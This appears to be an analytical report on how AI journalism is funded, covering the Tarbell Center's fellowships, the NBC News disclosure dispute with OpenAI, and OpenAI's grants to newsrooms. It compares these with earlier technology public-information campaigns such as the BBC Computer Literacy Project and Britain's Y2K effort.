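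Tarbell has also made reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a much bigger fund for whole newsrooms, which Tarbell announced in October 2026. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. The first two went to projects at the public broadcaster NPR: $250,000 for a reporting team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Together they total almost twice the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had committed over the previous four years.

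Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, a foundation set up to manage the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

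Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, says one firewall keeps donors out of Tarbell's work and another keeps Tarbell out of its partner newsrooms' decisions. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

Fellows reach different audiences depending on where they work. This table groups some of Tarbell's partner newsrooms and past hosts by their main audience.

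| Main audience | Newsrooms |
|---|---|
| The whole public | NBC News, CBS News, NPR, *USA Today*, *The Guardian*, *Los Angeles Times*, *The Seattle Times*, *Time* |
| People interested in business | Bloomberg, *Fortune*, CNBC |
| People interested in technology or science | The Verge, The Information, TechCrunch, *MIT Technology Review*, Rest of World, *Scientific American* |

A placement at CBS News or *The Seattle Times* can reach people who never look for AI news, while one at TechCrunch reaches people who already read a lot of it. But a fellow at a broadcaster may write mainly for the website, where readers choose what to open. Most of the general outlets here are also ones people turn to for news, unlike a pop station such as Heart.

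In a review reproduced by Manifund, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether this kind of journalism needs more money, because he never runs short of technology reporting to read. But he looks for AI news every day. His doubt is a good reason to send fewer fellows to technology sites and more to local papers and broadcasters.

### The NBC News dispute

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made a series of legal threats against non-profit organisations that had criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow who had joined NBC about a month earlier.

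Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. OpenAI's representatives pointed out that the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's funders. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection to its own article.

Semafor published Tani's account on 7 December. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, had published its own critical article around the time Semafor began asking questions.

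OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, so others made most of the public case against the fellowship. Supporters of faster AI development told Tani that newsrooms were accepting free labour and letting donors bias their coverage. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, and acknowledged a handful about AI's benefits. It also noted that NBC had announced major layoffs in October, soon after taking on a reporter whose salary came from outside funding.

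Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the foundation had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said fellows worked under those outlets' own editors.

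Tani agreed with parts of both cases. He wrote that fellows had produced scoops, including stories that were positive about AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and that OpenAI deserved close scrutiny. But with trust in the media so low, he thought editors "may want to think twice" before taking on reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the subject they cover. Semafor itself had a Tarbell fellow on its staff earlier in 2025, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

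No public evidence shows that Tarbell or the Future of Life Institute asked for the NBC story or changed it. The story was about a famous, powerful company threatening its critics, and many editors would have run it without a subsidy. The institute's contribution was also small, although it was probably a larger share of Tarbell's income in 2025, since the $26 million includes grants made in 2026.

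But OpenAI's narrower complaint was fair. Readers of a story about a quarrel between a company and a campaign group would want to know that the group had funded the organisation paying the reporter. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the institute's grant under 2024, so NBC could have included the disclosure from the start. By adding it only after a complaint, NBC made an ordinary funding link look like something it had hidden.

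### Money from AI companies

OpenAI has also given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). That is close to everything Tarbell has raised. Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Much of the money has passed through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, both of which have at times employed Tofel as a consultant.

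In July 2026, OpenAI renewed its funding for the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The Lenfest programme began in October 2024 with matching contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft, and has put full-time AI engineers into 11 American news organisations for two years each. In September 2026, OpenAI promised the programme another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its own products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Microsoft had not decided whether to continue after 2027.

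Lenfest fellows do a very different job from Tarbell fellows. One, at *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, built a chatbot that searches the paper's archive back to the 1970s. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* profiles another, who works on how small local newsrooms can make better newspapers with fewer resources. Neither job involves reporting on OpenAI. A programme like this can keep a local paper in business and its reporters working, but it doesn't give readers more stories about AI's risks or benefits.

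Money for using AI could still affect how a newsroom reports on AI. Staff who use a company's product every day may come to like it, or may find its faults sooner than other reporters would. The credits also save a newsroom money it would miss. The *Inquirer* processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Tofel suspects that OpenAI sees its grants as marketing and hopes they will encourage newsrooms to adopt its products and perhaps soften calls for regulation.

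Werdmuller (2026), in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, describes a better experience. He took part as ProPublica's senior director of technology, is not enthusiastic about AI, and never felt he had to give up his cautious approach. However, his account is about the choice of tools, and a newsroom can choose its software carefully and still be reluctant to investigate the company that supplies it.

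Some grants can pay for either purpose. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 non-profits, with community journalism and media as one of three priorities. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use any particular product, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). A local newsroom could therefore spend its grant on a reporter who investigates OpenAI, if its editor were willing.

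OpenAI also bought a media outlet in 2026, the technology and business talk show TBPN. An owner has much more power than a donor, because it can replace the presenters, change the format or close the show. It can promise to leave editorial decisions alone, but it also decides whether to keep that promise. TBPN's audience already follows technology, so the purchase does little to reach the general public directly, though reporters at general outlets may pick up stories from its interviews.

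### What a firewall can prevent

Money can influence coverage even when no donor phones an editor to demand a story. People who consider a firewall sufficient usually have that kind of direct pressure in mind.

| Form of influence | Example | Can a firewall prevent it? | Can a disclosure prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of stories | A donor asks an editor to soften an article | Yes, if editors enforce it | No, but it may discourage the donor |
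| Choice of people | A funder picks reporters who share its worries | No | No |
| Choice of topics | A funder pays for investigations of AI companies but not for reporting on hospitals | No | No, but it tells readers where to look |
| Self-censorship | An editor drops a story that might upset a funder | No | No |

There is reasonable evidence that Tarbell's firewall stops donors from directing coverage. Fellows have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and the host newsrooms' editors have reputations to protect. Roose, whose podcast received the $480,000, said that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Most of these people benefit from the money, but a donor's attempt to dictate a story would be very newsworthy, and no reporter has published an account of one.

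A funder chooses people before any firewall applies. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, staff member sawyer (2025) mentions vetting more than 2,000 applications. If there are still about 16 places, fewer than one applicant in a hundred gets one. Newsrooms interview candidates only after Tarbell has, so editors choose among people Tarbell already likes. Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, not on ideology. But a selector who thinks AI may soon transform the world could sincerely conclude that an applicant who dismisses the idea doesn't understand the subject. Sawyer also writes that the fellows will "shape how the world understands transformative AI", which is an ambition similar to a campaigner's.

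Funders can also choose topics openly. AJI, an American journalism institute linked to the news site NOTUS, has adopted the Institute for Nonprofit News's standards, which forbid donors to review or influence articles but let them fund coverage of particular subjects. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the priorities of Tarbell's new fund, which include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, AI policy, incidents, explainers, effects on jobs, developments in China and "AI's transformative potential".

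That list is broader than the critics suggest, and the explainers could help fill the gap that Betts found. Still, a newsroom that wants $300,000 has a good reason to propose investigating AI lobbying rather than, say, water companies. The money biases newsrooms towards covering AI, and perhaps towards holding companies to account, more than towards any particular conclusion.

The *Washington Examiner*'s review can't show how large this effect is, because it had no comparison group. Chatbots, deepfakes and data centres were in the news anyway, and staff reporters covered them too. A better test would compare fellows' articles with those of staff AI reporters at the same outlets in the same months. The *Examiner*'s other example is weaker. It noted that the online magazine The Argument received $1 million from Coefficient Giving and later ran several articles critical of AI, but the grant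 was for journalism about economic growth and related policies.

Self-censorship is the hardest influence to detect, because it leaves no article to examine. Tofel trusts editors to stay independent but warns that larger grants increase "the temptation not to bite the hand offering it". The Lenfest programme could easily create that temptation, because Lenfest has encouraged all 11 newsrooms to apply again and its chief executive expects no more than half to return. An editor with a damaging but not quite finished story about OpenAI in the month the application is due could decide that the story needs a few more weeks, even if OpenAI says nothing. A Tarbell fellow hoping for a second year could also hesitate over a story about Coefficient Giving.

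Several funders with different interests would reduce this risk, since a newsroom could do without any one of them. Partly for this reason, Tofel is less worried about the coming wave of gifts from individuals who made money from AI than about company grants. Tarbell lacks that protection while a single foundation provides 89% of its money. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an AI newsletter with its own views. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving is the newsletter's main funder too, and that the newsletter is editorially independent of its funders.

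### What a disclosure should include

Tofel argues that a newsroom should name the original source of the money as well as the intermediary. Most NBC readers would have learned nothing about the Future of Life Institute from a note that a reporter was a Tarbell fellow. Similarly, a paper with a Lenfest engineer should mention OpenAI's money when it reports on OpenAI.

Some links are harder to spot because they run through a funder's investments. On the day in November 2026 that Anthropic set the price for its shares, the *New York Times* published an opinion essay about Anthropic's employees by Jasmine Sun, whom the newspaper had just hired. Earlier that year, Sun had received $50,000 as a resident reporter at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owned Anthropic shares worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The essay did not mention this.

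The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) described the case in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* ("Anthropic investor reported to have funded *New York Times* columnist", 2026). The article relied on ZeroHedge, an American website that is a weak source on its own, and neither site had a reply from the *Times*. Omidyar Network said its residents had full editorial independence. Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, said it had funded only an earlier article about data centres, which disclosed the grant. 凤凰网 found no direct evidence that any investor had influenced the essay.

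If the account is right, the *Times* could easily have added a sentence about the residency and let readers judge for themselves. Funders are also starting to address such links. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, published guidance for funders because their donors, staff and board members often have close ties to organisations that newsrooms cover, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

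A funding disclosure is harder to broadcast than to print. One for the NBC story might read: "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. The Future of Life Institute, which appears in this report, is one of Tarbell's funders." A newsreader would need about seven seconds to read those 22 words, more than a third of a twenty-second bulletin item, and a listener who had never heard of either organisation would learn little from them. A radio editor will probably put the disclosure only on the website, where few listeners will see it.

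The editor could instead give stories about a fellow's funders to a staff reporter. That works for a group like the Future of Life Institute, which is seldom in the news. It is much harder for Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose foundation provides most of Tarbell's money, was an early investor in the company, and a fellow who had to avoid it, and perhaps its competitors too, would have little left to report on.

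## Earlier public-information campaigns on technology

Paying reporters to cover a technical subject for general outlets is a recent practice. Earlier campaigners and officials used magazine articles, a radio serial, television programmes, advertisements and press briefings. Five cases, one American and four British, are worth comparing because they differ in who controlled the message.

| Case | Who approached whom | Who decided the content | Tone |
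|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–47 | Scientists went to magazines, broadcasters and politicians | Scientists wrote, editors chose what to run | Frightening |
| *The Archers*, from 1951 | A farmer suggested it to the BBC | The BBC, using some ministry material | Everyday, with some suspense |
| *Horizon* film, 1978, and Computer Literacy Project, 1982–89 | The BBC made the film, and officials then asked broadcasters for more | The BBC | Alarming, then encouraging |
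| Action 2000, 1998–2000 | A government-sponsored company went to journalists and bought advertising | The company in advertisements, journalists in news | Urgent for firms, calm for the public |
| Science Media Centre, from 2002 | The centre offers scientists to reporters | Journalists | Varies with the experts |

### Fear after Hiroshima

The public already feared the atomic bomb when the American scientists who had built it began campaigning. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing in August 1945, a radio broadcaster said that "for all we know we have created a Frankenstein", according to Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*. Days later the magazine editor Norman Cousins wrote of a "fear of irrational death" in the *Saturday Review*. The scientists tried to turn this fear into support for an international body to control atomic weapons and, at home, a civilian agency to run atomic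 energy instead of the army.

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, lobbied Congress, and wrote and broadcast for the general public. In January 1946 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey told readers of the mass-market weekly *Collier's* that he was writing to frighten them. Editors accepted such articles because the bomb was the biggest story in the world and few people could explain it.

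The scientists won their domestic campaign in 1946, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of a book by the historian Jessica Wang, credits the federation with organising support among the general public as well as influential politicians. Frightened readers could write to a senator about the bill before Congress, but such letters could not secure Moscow's agreement, which international control required. Research on fear appeals suggests that this difference matters, because warnings work better when they tell people what they can do.

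The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the bomb's early light*, describes how public fear of the atomic bomb faded. He studied newspapers, magazines, religious writing and radio from 1945 to 1950. Kirkus Reviews noted that these sources included everything from forecasts of atomic cars to predictions of human extinction, so the scientists were never the only people telling the public about the subject. In Boyer's account, many people felt too helpless to keep thinking about the danger. In the summer of 1946, the American military tested two bombs on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. Most of the ships stayed afloat after the first explosion, and the bomb began to seem less terrible than the scientists had said.

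As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, Americans who still dreaded atomic war could decide that their country needed more bombs than its rival. The scientists' descriptions of ruined cities supported that conclusion just as well as they supported international control. Boyer's account is persuasive, but it can't show that a calmer campaign would have done better. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the discovery of atomic spies would have damaged any proposal to share control with Moscow.

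Public concern rose again in the 1950s over fallout from bomb tests, then fell after a 1963 treaty banned all tests except those underground. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* quotes I. F. Stone, a sceptical Washington journalist, who wrote that "peace has broken out". The superpowers kept their weapons and went on testing, but nobody could film an underground explosion or find its fallout in milk. The campaigners had won a real reform, but it took away the news events that had kept their larger cause in the papers.

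### Farming advice inside a drama

After the Second World War, the BBC had trouble getting farmers to listen to useful information. Britain still rationed food, and the Ministry of Agriculture wanted farms to produce more. Much of the BBC's farming output consisted of dry talks by ministry experts, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The Archers*. The Open University's *Educating Archers* reports that Godfrey Baseley, the producer in charge, recalled that he couldn't find listeners for "the standard BBC-type of farming programme".

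In 1948 Baseley asked farmers for ideas at a meeting with the ministry and the National Farmers' Union. Henry Burtt, a Lincolnshire farmer, said they wanted "a farming Dick Barton", after the hero of a popular radio thriller. Baseley came to agree that farming had risks as great as the thriller's, according to Country Life's *The Legacy*. A BBC manager allowed a pilot of *The Archers*, *Dick Barton*'s writers wrote the scripts, and the national run began on 1 January 1951. The first episode included material from the ministry.

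In the first year of the BBC serial *The Archers*, the farmer at its centre, Dan Archer, retired his working horses, Boxer and Blossom. The BBC connects this storyline with the mechanisation of British farms. Listeners heard a man they knew make the decision, and those who had never driven a tractor could still care about the horses. A ministry expert covering the same subject might have compared the cost of a tractor with the cost of feeding two horses.

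Accounts differ on who controlled the message. The media scholar Stephen Coleman (2008) describes the early *Archers* as a vehicle for the ministry's information. Norman Painting, who acted in the serial for decades, said in an interview for Connected Histories of the BBC that the writers visited farms with its agricultural editor to make the stories real "without appearing to be spokespeople for anybody", whether the ministry, the farmers' union or a pressure group.

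Both accounts could be true, since officials could supply facts while writers decided what happened to the characters. But when a character praised a new method of growing barley, listeners could not tell whether the idea came from a scriptwriter or a civil servant, whereas the audience for a talk knew that an official was speaking. The arrangement probably seemed harmless because almost everybody wanted more food, but it would seem much less harmless on a subject that divided the audience.

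It is hard to tell whether *The Archers* changed farming, because farmers in the 1950s also had guaranteed prices and a shortage of workers, both good reasons to buy tractors. The serial's survival for three-quarters of a century shows that people like the story, but not that it influenced farmers. The BBC now describes it as "no longer overtly educational", though civil servants have stayed interested in it. For *Agri-Tech and The Archers* (2014), a post on a government blog, a civil servant interviewed Steve Peacock, who had until recently been the serial's agriculture adviser, about how it kept up with modern farming.

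### From a television film to a national campaign

The BBC's campaign to teach adults about computers grew out of a piece of journalism, *Now the Chips Are Down*, a film in the science series *Horizon* that BBC 2 broadcast at 10.15 pm on 31 March 1978. Its listing advertised a driverless tractor, a warehouse without staff and a future "both sensational and frightening", in which microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs.

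Edward Goldwyn, the director of the BBC film *Now The Chips Are Down* (1978), spent more than two and a half years on it. He worried that nobody in government was taking the subject seriously, according to Tilly Blyth's *Computing for the Masses* (2012). He ended the film with a blank screen and the words "The silence is terrifying. It's time we talked about the future." The BBC followed it with a live studio discussion with a researcher from Sussex University, the technical director of the electronics company GEC and the research director of a trade union, according to the BBC's listing for the programme.

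The prime minister's office asked for a copy of the film that night, and a union made 78 copies to show its members. In May an MP asked the government what it had done to consider the effect of microprocessors on jobs. Blyth's account relies partly on the memory of Goldwyn, the film's director, who may overstate its influence. The timing also helped, because unemployment was rising and Britain had recently needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, so politicians were already worried about falling behind.

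The BBC's campaign, the Computer Literacy Project, began nearly four years after this film. Its producers recalled in an interview for the BBC (2018) that the Manpower Services Commission, the government's training agency, had told broadcasters they should help by making more programmes. In early 1980 Sheila Innes, who ran the BBC's continuing education television, sent two of her staff to find out about microelectronics. The commission paid £10,000 for them to visit seven countries. They produced three documentaries, *The Silicon Factor*, and a report that went to every MP. The BBC then planned the project, modelling it on its earlier campaign to teach adults to read.

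Goldwyn had wanted to shake people up, but the new team wanted them to try a computer for themselves. David Allen, the project's editor, said, "We didn't want people to be controlled by it, but to control it." Viewers worried about their jobs could now watch a series, ring an advice line, join a class or write a simple program.

They also needed a machine to practise on, but each make of computer used its own version of the programming language BASIC. The manufacturers refused to adopt a common version unless the BBC or the government paid for the chips. The BBC therefore wrote a specification and chose Acorn, a small Cambridge company, to build the BBC Micro. Many people at the BBC thought a broadcaster should not be doing this. According to Blyth's *The legacy of BBC Micro*, John Radcliffe, the executive producer, had to convince managers that the plan would not give one company an excessive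 advantage.

The first series, *The Computer Programme*, began on 11 January 1982. Blyth gathered these figures, several of them from the BBC's written archives:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Audience for each late-night programme on BBC One | 500,000 to 1.2 million |
| Adults who saw at least one programme | 16% |
| BBC Micros the BBC first expected to sell | 12,000 |
| Sold by May 1982 | 13,385 |
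| Sold in the UK by October 1983 | 160,000 |
| Sold by January 1986 | about 500,000 |
| Enquiries to the advice service by November 1982 | 120,000 |
| Sales of the course book *30 Hour BASIC*, first nine months of 1982 | 100,000 |

*The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, a history on the BBC's website, gives a slightly larger reach of 18%. It also puts sales of the BBC Micro at more than 2 million by 1983, which can't be right if BBC files from November 1983 record 200,000.

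The BBC wanted to reach adults who had never used a computer, but in 1982 the typical main user of a BBC Micro was a middle-class man under 45 with some experience of computers. Sales are therefore a poor guide to whether the project reached its intended audience, and evening classes are better evidence. A guide to part-time courses in London listed 106 computer courses in 1981–82, 241 in 1983–84 and 299 in 1984–85. The number of courses for beginners roughly tripled between 1981–82 and 1983–84, and the guide introduced a separate heading for BBC computer courses.

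Even so, Blyth asks whether all this would have happened anyway. Home computers were becoming cheap, and Sinclair's ZX81 sold 1.5 million without the BBC's name on it. Blyth also surveyed people who had been interested in computing in the 1980s, most of whom had used a BBC Micro. Nearly a third said they hadn't known about the project at the time. The BBC probably sped up a change already under way and brought in some people who would otherwise have come to computing late.

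Government departments backed the project throughout, but BBC staff decided the programmes' content. The BBC was less independent of commercial interests. By 1983 it had made an estimated £2.5 million profit from a computer that its own presenters demonstrated on air, which gave it a financial reason to be enthusiastic.

### Warning about the millennium bug without causing panic

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read the date as 1900 and fail. Newspapers ran more and more stories about this "millennium bug" during the 1990s. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas recalls fears that power would be cut, water supplies would fail, and bank records would disappear, along with everyone's savings and debts.

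The British government sponsored a company, Action 2000, to deal with the millennium bug. Its task was to ensure "no material disruption" to essential services and to keep the public confident that those services would continue as normal, according to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999). It had to worry small firms enough that they checked their computers without frightening households into panic buying, even though both groups watched the same television and read the same newspapers.

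In 1998 Gwynneth Flower, the managing director of Action 2000, advised people to stock up on long-life milk, tinned food and biscuits, and the Cabinet Office hurried to stop panic buying, according to The Register's *Action 2000 to put the frightners on* (1999). In April 1999 Elizabeth Allen, who ran Action 2000's publicity, promised "shock tactics" and said the company had not frightened people enough. In June it published a booklet for the public, *Facts not Fiction*.

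Action 2000's budget grew quickly. In January 1998 ministers offered it up to £1 million a year, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. They raised this to £17 million after a speech by Tony Blair that spring (Accountancy Age's *Y2K measures ‘built on sand’*). By June Action 2000 had awarded a £10 million marketing contract (Marketing Week's *FCA! nets 10m Millennium Bug*, 1998). The Register gave a figure of £50 million for 1998 alone, but a minister later told MPs that the whole public information campaign had cost £16 million (Hansard's *Millennium Bug*), which fits the other figures much better.

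Action 2000 spent its first £3.76 million of advertising money between mid-July and the end of September 1998, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1998).

| Medium | Spending | Audience measured | Share reached | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | £1.7 million | ABC1 adults | 84.2% | 4.5 |
| National newspapers | £1.22 million | Managers responsible for 10 to 300 staff | 96% | 13 |
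| Posters | £0.72 million | ABC1 adults | 51.5% | 27 |
| Regional newspapers | £0.12 million | ABC1 adults | 6.4% | 2.6 |

Few campaign groups could copy Action 2000's campaign. It was expensive, and Action 2000 could buy airtime for public information despite Britain's ban on political advertising, which might block a campaign group. Action 2000 also got a good deal of free help. Barclays put leaflets in the bank statements of more than 400,000 business customers, and NatWest printed a message on another 300,000 statements.

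Action 2000 also held a press briefing every six weeks from January 1998 and got to know the reporters who regularly covered the millennium bug, according to the UK Government review *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). It published the readiness of each essential service as a traffic-light rating, with blue for no identified risk of serious disruption, and had independent assessors check the results. It used Flower and its chairman, the former regulator Don Cruickshank, as spokespeople instead of ministers, and persuaded supermarkets to speak for themselves about food supplies. Over the New Year, reporters could work inside the government's Millennium Centre in London and question officials as news came in.

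Officials had decided early to publish what they knew, including the bad news. They reasoned that a general fear, such as "computers will fail", is almost impossible to answer, but somebody can check a specific one, such as whether a particular water company is ready. The International Civil Aviation Organization waited too long. It did not give the public access to its website on airport and airline readiness until December 1999, and newspapers went on printing stories about planes falling from the sky.

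According to the review, some journalists still saw scare stories as good copy despite the briefings, and national newspapers in particular took little interest in good news. Action 2000 therefore paid to publicise the good news itself. It sent a booklet to British homes in November 1999, and in December it sponsored a page in 600 regional and local papers with statements from local services and their helpline numbers.

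The government's review also illustrates a successful campaign by imagining a businessperson's day, with 13 encounters with the campaign between waking up and switching on the television at night. Three of these are journalism: an interview on *Today* at the start of the day, and later a trade magazine article and a newspaper editorial. The other ten include posters, advertisements, bank inserts, telephone calls and a visit from an adviser.

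By the end, 86% of small and medium-sized firms were ready for the date change, according to the same review. In March 1998, a quarter of businesses had reportedly not started work. Nobody knows how many would have acted without the advertisements, because their banks, customers and suppliers were also pressing them. During 1999, officials surveyed about 2,000 adults a month to measure attitudes to the bug before and after each burst of publicity. A minister later explained this method to Parliament but gave no results (Hansard, 2000).

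### Whether the danger was exaggerated or averted

Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed about why ever since. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. He puts spending at up to $500 billion worldwide and notes that Eastern European countries that had done little or nothing to prepare fared equally well.

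Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available a year earlier. A leading consultancy had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as companies' systems began to handle dates in the next financial year, leaving about twice as many for 2000. No critical systems failed in 1999, so the best forecast was that none would fail in 2000 either, and most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

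Quiggin's argument has a gap, because many organisations had been repairing their systems before and during 1999, so the quiet year was partly a result of their work. He replies that some organisations were badly prepared and still had no serious trouble. He had also been publicly sceptical since 1998, and had some interest in being proved right.

People who did the repairs give a different account. One of them, writing in the Gulf Times, describes a medical screening program that had run perfectly for a decade but in January 2000 wrongly placed some women in a low-risk group, and they were told they needed no further tests. The writer says the repairs prevented tens of thousands of failures, but accepts that some suppliers sold customers upgrades they didn't need. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* put British spending at £20 billion and questioned the common comparison with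 Italy. The £1.6 million Italy supposedly spent covered only the running costs of its co-ordinating committee.

Both sides are probably partly right. The screening error shows that the bug could do harm, and the quiet New Year in unprepared countries suggests that a cheaper effort, concentrated on critical systems, would have prevented most of the harm. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned the bug, and more than 100 treated it as a baseless scare or as a passing boom in equipment sales. When people prevent a danger, those who warned of it should expect some dismissal afterward, and may find people less willing to listen next time.

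Newspapers had done little to test the warnings beforehand. Most Australian dailies ran a regular column on the bug, usually weekly, but Quiggin counts only two regular commentators, himself included, who doubted the official view. Editors could have printed more sceptics but apparently did not consider them newsworthy until the danger had passed.

### A press office for scientists

The Science Media Centre, an independent press office, grew out of scientists' anger at news coverage. In the late 1990s newspapers ran many stories about genetically modified crops, which they called "Frankenfoods". In 2000 a House of Lords committee found that public trust in scientific advice to government was in crisis, according to a book review by CPBML, a British communist party. The centre opened in 2002. Its founding director, Fiona Fox, agreed in a University of Oxford podcast (2025) that it was very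 much a reaction to such coverage, and gave genetically modified crops as her main example.

Fox had come from an aid agency, where her problem was that editors had little interest in developing countries. She says she was fed up with needing "random B-list celebrities" to get overseas aid into the news. Genetically modified food was already on the front pages, but she thought too few scientists were willing to talk about it.

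The centre therefore works mainly on stories that are already in the news or about to be. It keeps a database of about 3,000 researchers, sends reporters a round-up of expert comments when a story breaks, and holds briefings where journalists can question scientists directly. In 2020 it organised hundreds of briefings and round-ups on Covid-19 (Ireland, 2021, *‘I’m ridiculously positive about the media’s coverage of COVID-19’*). Reporters don't have to use any of this material, but many do because it gives them quotable experts without a morning of phone calls.

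Critics say this convenience lets the centre steer the news. In 2002 Ronan Bennett and Alan Rusbridger, then editor of *The Guardian*, called the centre a lobby group. According to Wikipedia's *Science Media Centre*, a 2013 article in *Nature* reported the complaint that the centre behaved more like a PR agency for science than a source of accurate information. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, accuses the centre of favouring industry on subjects such as genetically modified food.

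Fox rejects the charge. She told U.S. Right to Know that the centre reflects the evidence and the views of the researchers on its database, and that neither scientists nor British news journalists complain to it about pro-industry bias. As a press office for controversial science, the centre expects criticism from "groups outside mainstream science".

That reply answers only part of the complaint. The centre serves scientists and reporters, so they are not the most likely people to object to it. A press office can also influence an article without changing a word of it, by choosing which five experts a busy reporter hears from. But the critics have strong views about the industries concerned, and might see bias in any panel that disagreed with them.

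A dispute in 2023 shows how this can happen without secrecy. The centre held a briefing on ultra-processed food at which five scientists played down the risks. Three of them had received research funding from manufacturers or held senior positions in organisations that manufacturers funded. The centre had given journalists the scientists' declarations of interest, but the news reports left them out, so readers never learned of the links.

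Scientists have also objected to the centre, for nearly the opposite reason. They criticised it for holding press conferences on a study suggesting that the world had slightly more time to cut greenhouse gas emissions than people had thought, and on a trial of a disputed treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome. Fox writes in *Inconvenient truths* that she had expected attacks from vocal critics of this research, but not from within the scientific community. The centre's decision to publicise the climate study suggests that it does not exist only to protect the scientific consensus.

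Fox was "ridiculously positive" about coverage of Covid-19, but the head of a press office is not a neutral judge, and nobody can say how reporters would have covered the pandemic without the centre. The centre's approach also depends on having journalists to brief. The Science Media Centre (2026) told a consultation on the BBC that specialist science, health and environment correspondents at Britain's main news outlets offer the best chance of accurate coverage, but a local radio station with three journalists has no such correspondent.

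### Working with national media

Nobody in these five cases combined a mass audience, full control of the wording and an independent voice. Action 2000 had a mass audience and control of the wording when it bought advertising, but had to give up that control whenever it briefed reporters. The Ministry of Agriculture reached an audience that its own experts had failed to reach, but it had to let scriptwriters decide what the fictional farmers did.

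The broadcasters' projects lasted longest when the outside body had something useful to give and did not insist on its own script. Officials gave the BBC farming knowledge in one case and a research trip in the other. A campaigner without public money could offer a drama producer a day with someone who does the job portrayed in the story, or a documentary maker access to a laboratory. Goldwyn's film benefited a lot from this kind of access. Intel refused to let his crew into its chip factory until Robert Noyce, one of its founders, overruled the decision.

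People who hear or see a striking programme also need somewhere to turn afterwards. The BBC arranged for more than 1,000 colleges, clubs and other organisations to take enquiries about computers, and had an advice service ready to answer more than 2,000 letters a week. Campaigners who cannot influence a programme can still prepare a telephone line, a local meeting or a short guide for its audience. The atomic scientists had something equivalent to offer while the bill on civilian control was before Congress, but nothing as practical after it passed.

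Advertising space is most useful for information that editors reasonably find dull. A newspaper will report that a water company might fail but ignore the company's announcement that it is ready. Campaigners who want to publicize good news or simple instructions may have to buy space or persuade a bank to include a leaflet in its mail to customers.

These comparisons have several limits. All five efforts were well known enough that historians, officials or journalists wrote about them, while campaigns that reached nobody left much less evidence. The organisers also supplied much of the evidence: the government reviewed Action 2000, the BBC wrote its own history of the Computer Literacy Project, and Fox is the main source on the Science Media Centre. The campaigns also had different aims, and getting a shop to check its till before a fixed date is much easier than getting two hostile governments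 to share control of a weapon.

The British cases also depended on a small number of channels and on institutions that most of the country used. In 1983 the American public television network PBS broadcast *The Computer Programme*, with an accompanying college course. Viewers liked the series, but it competed with far more channels than Britain's three, and the BBC had no strong links with American colleges. The BBC Micro sold poorly in America against Apple's computers. Acorn's American company sold 1,418 machines in 1984–85, compared with 135,269 for its British company.

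## Campaigns about AI in national newspapers and on air

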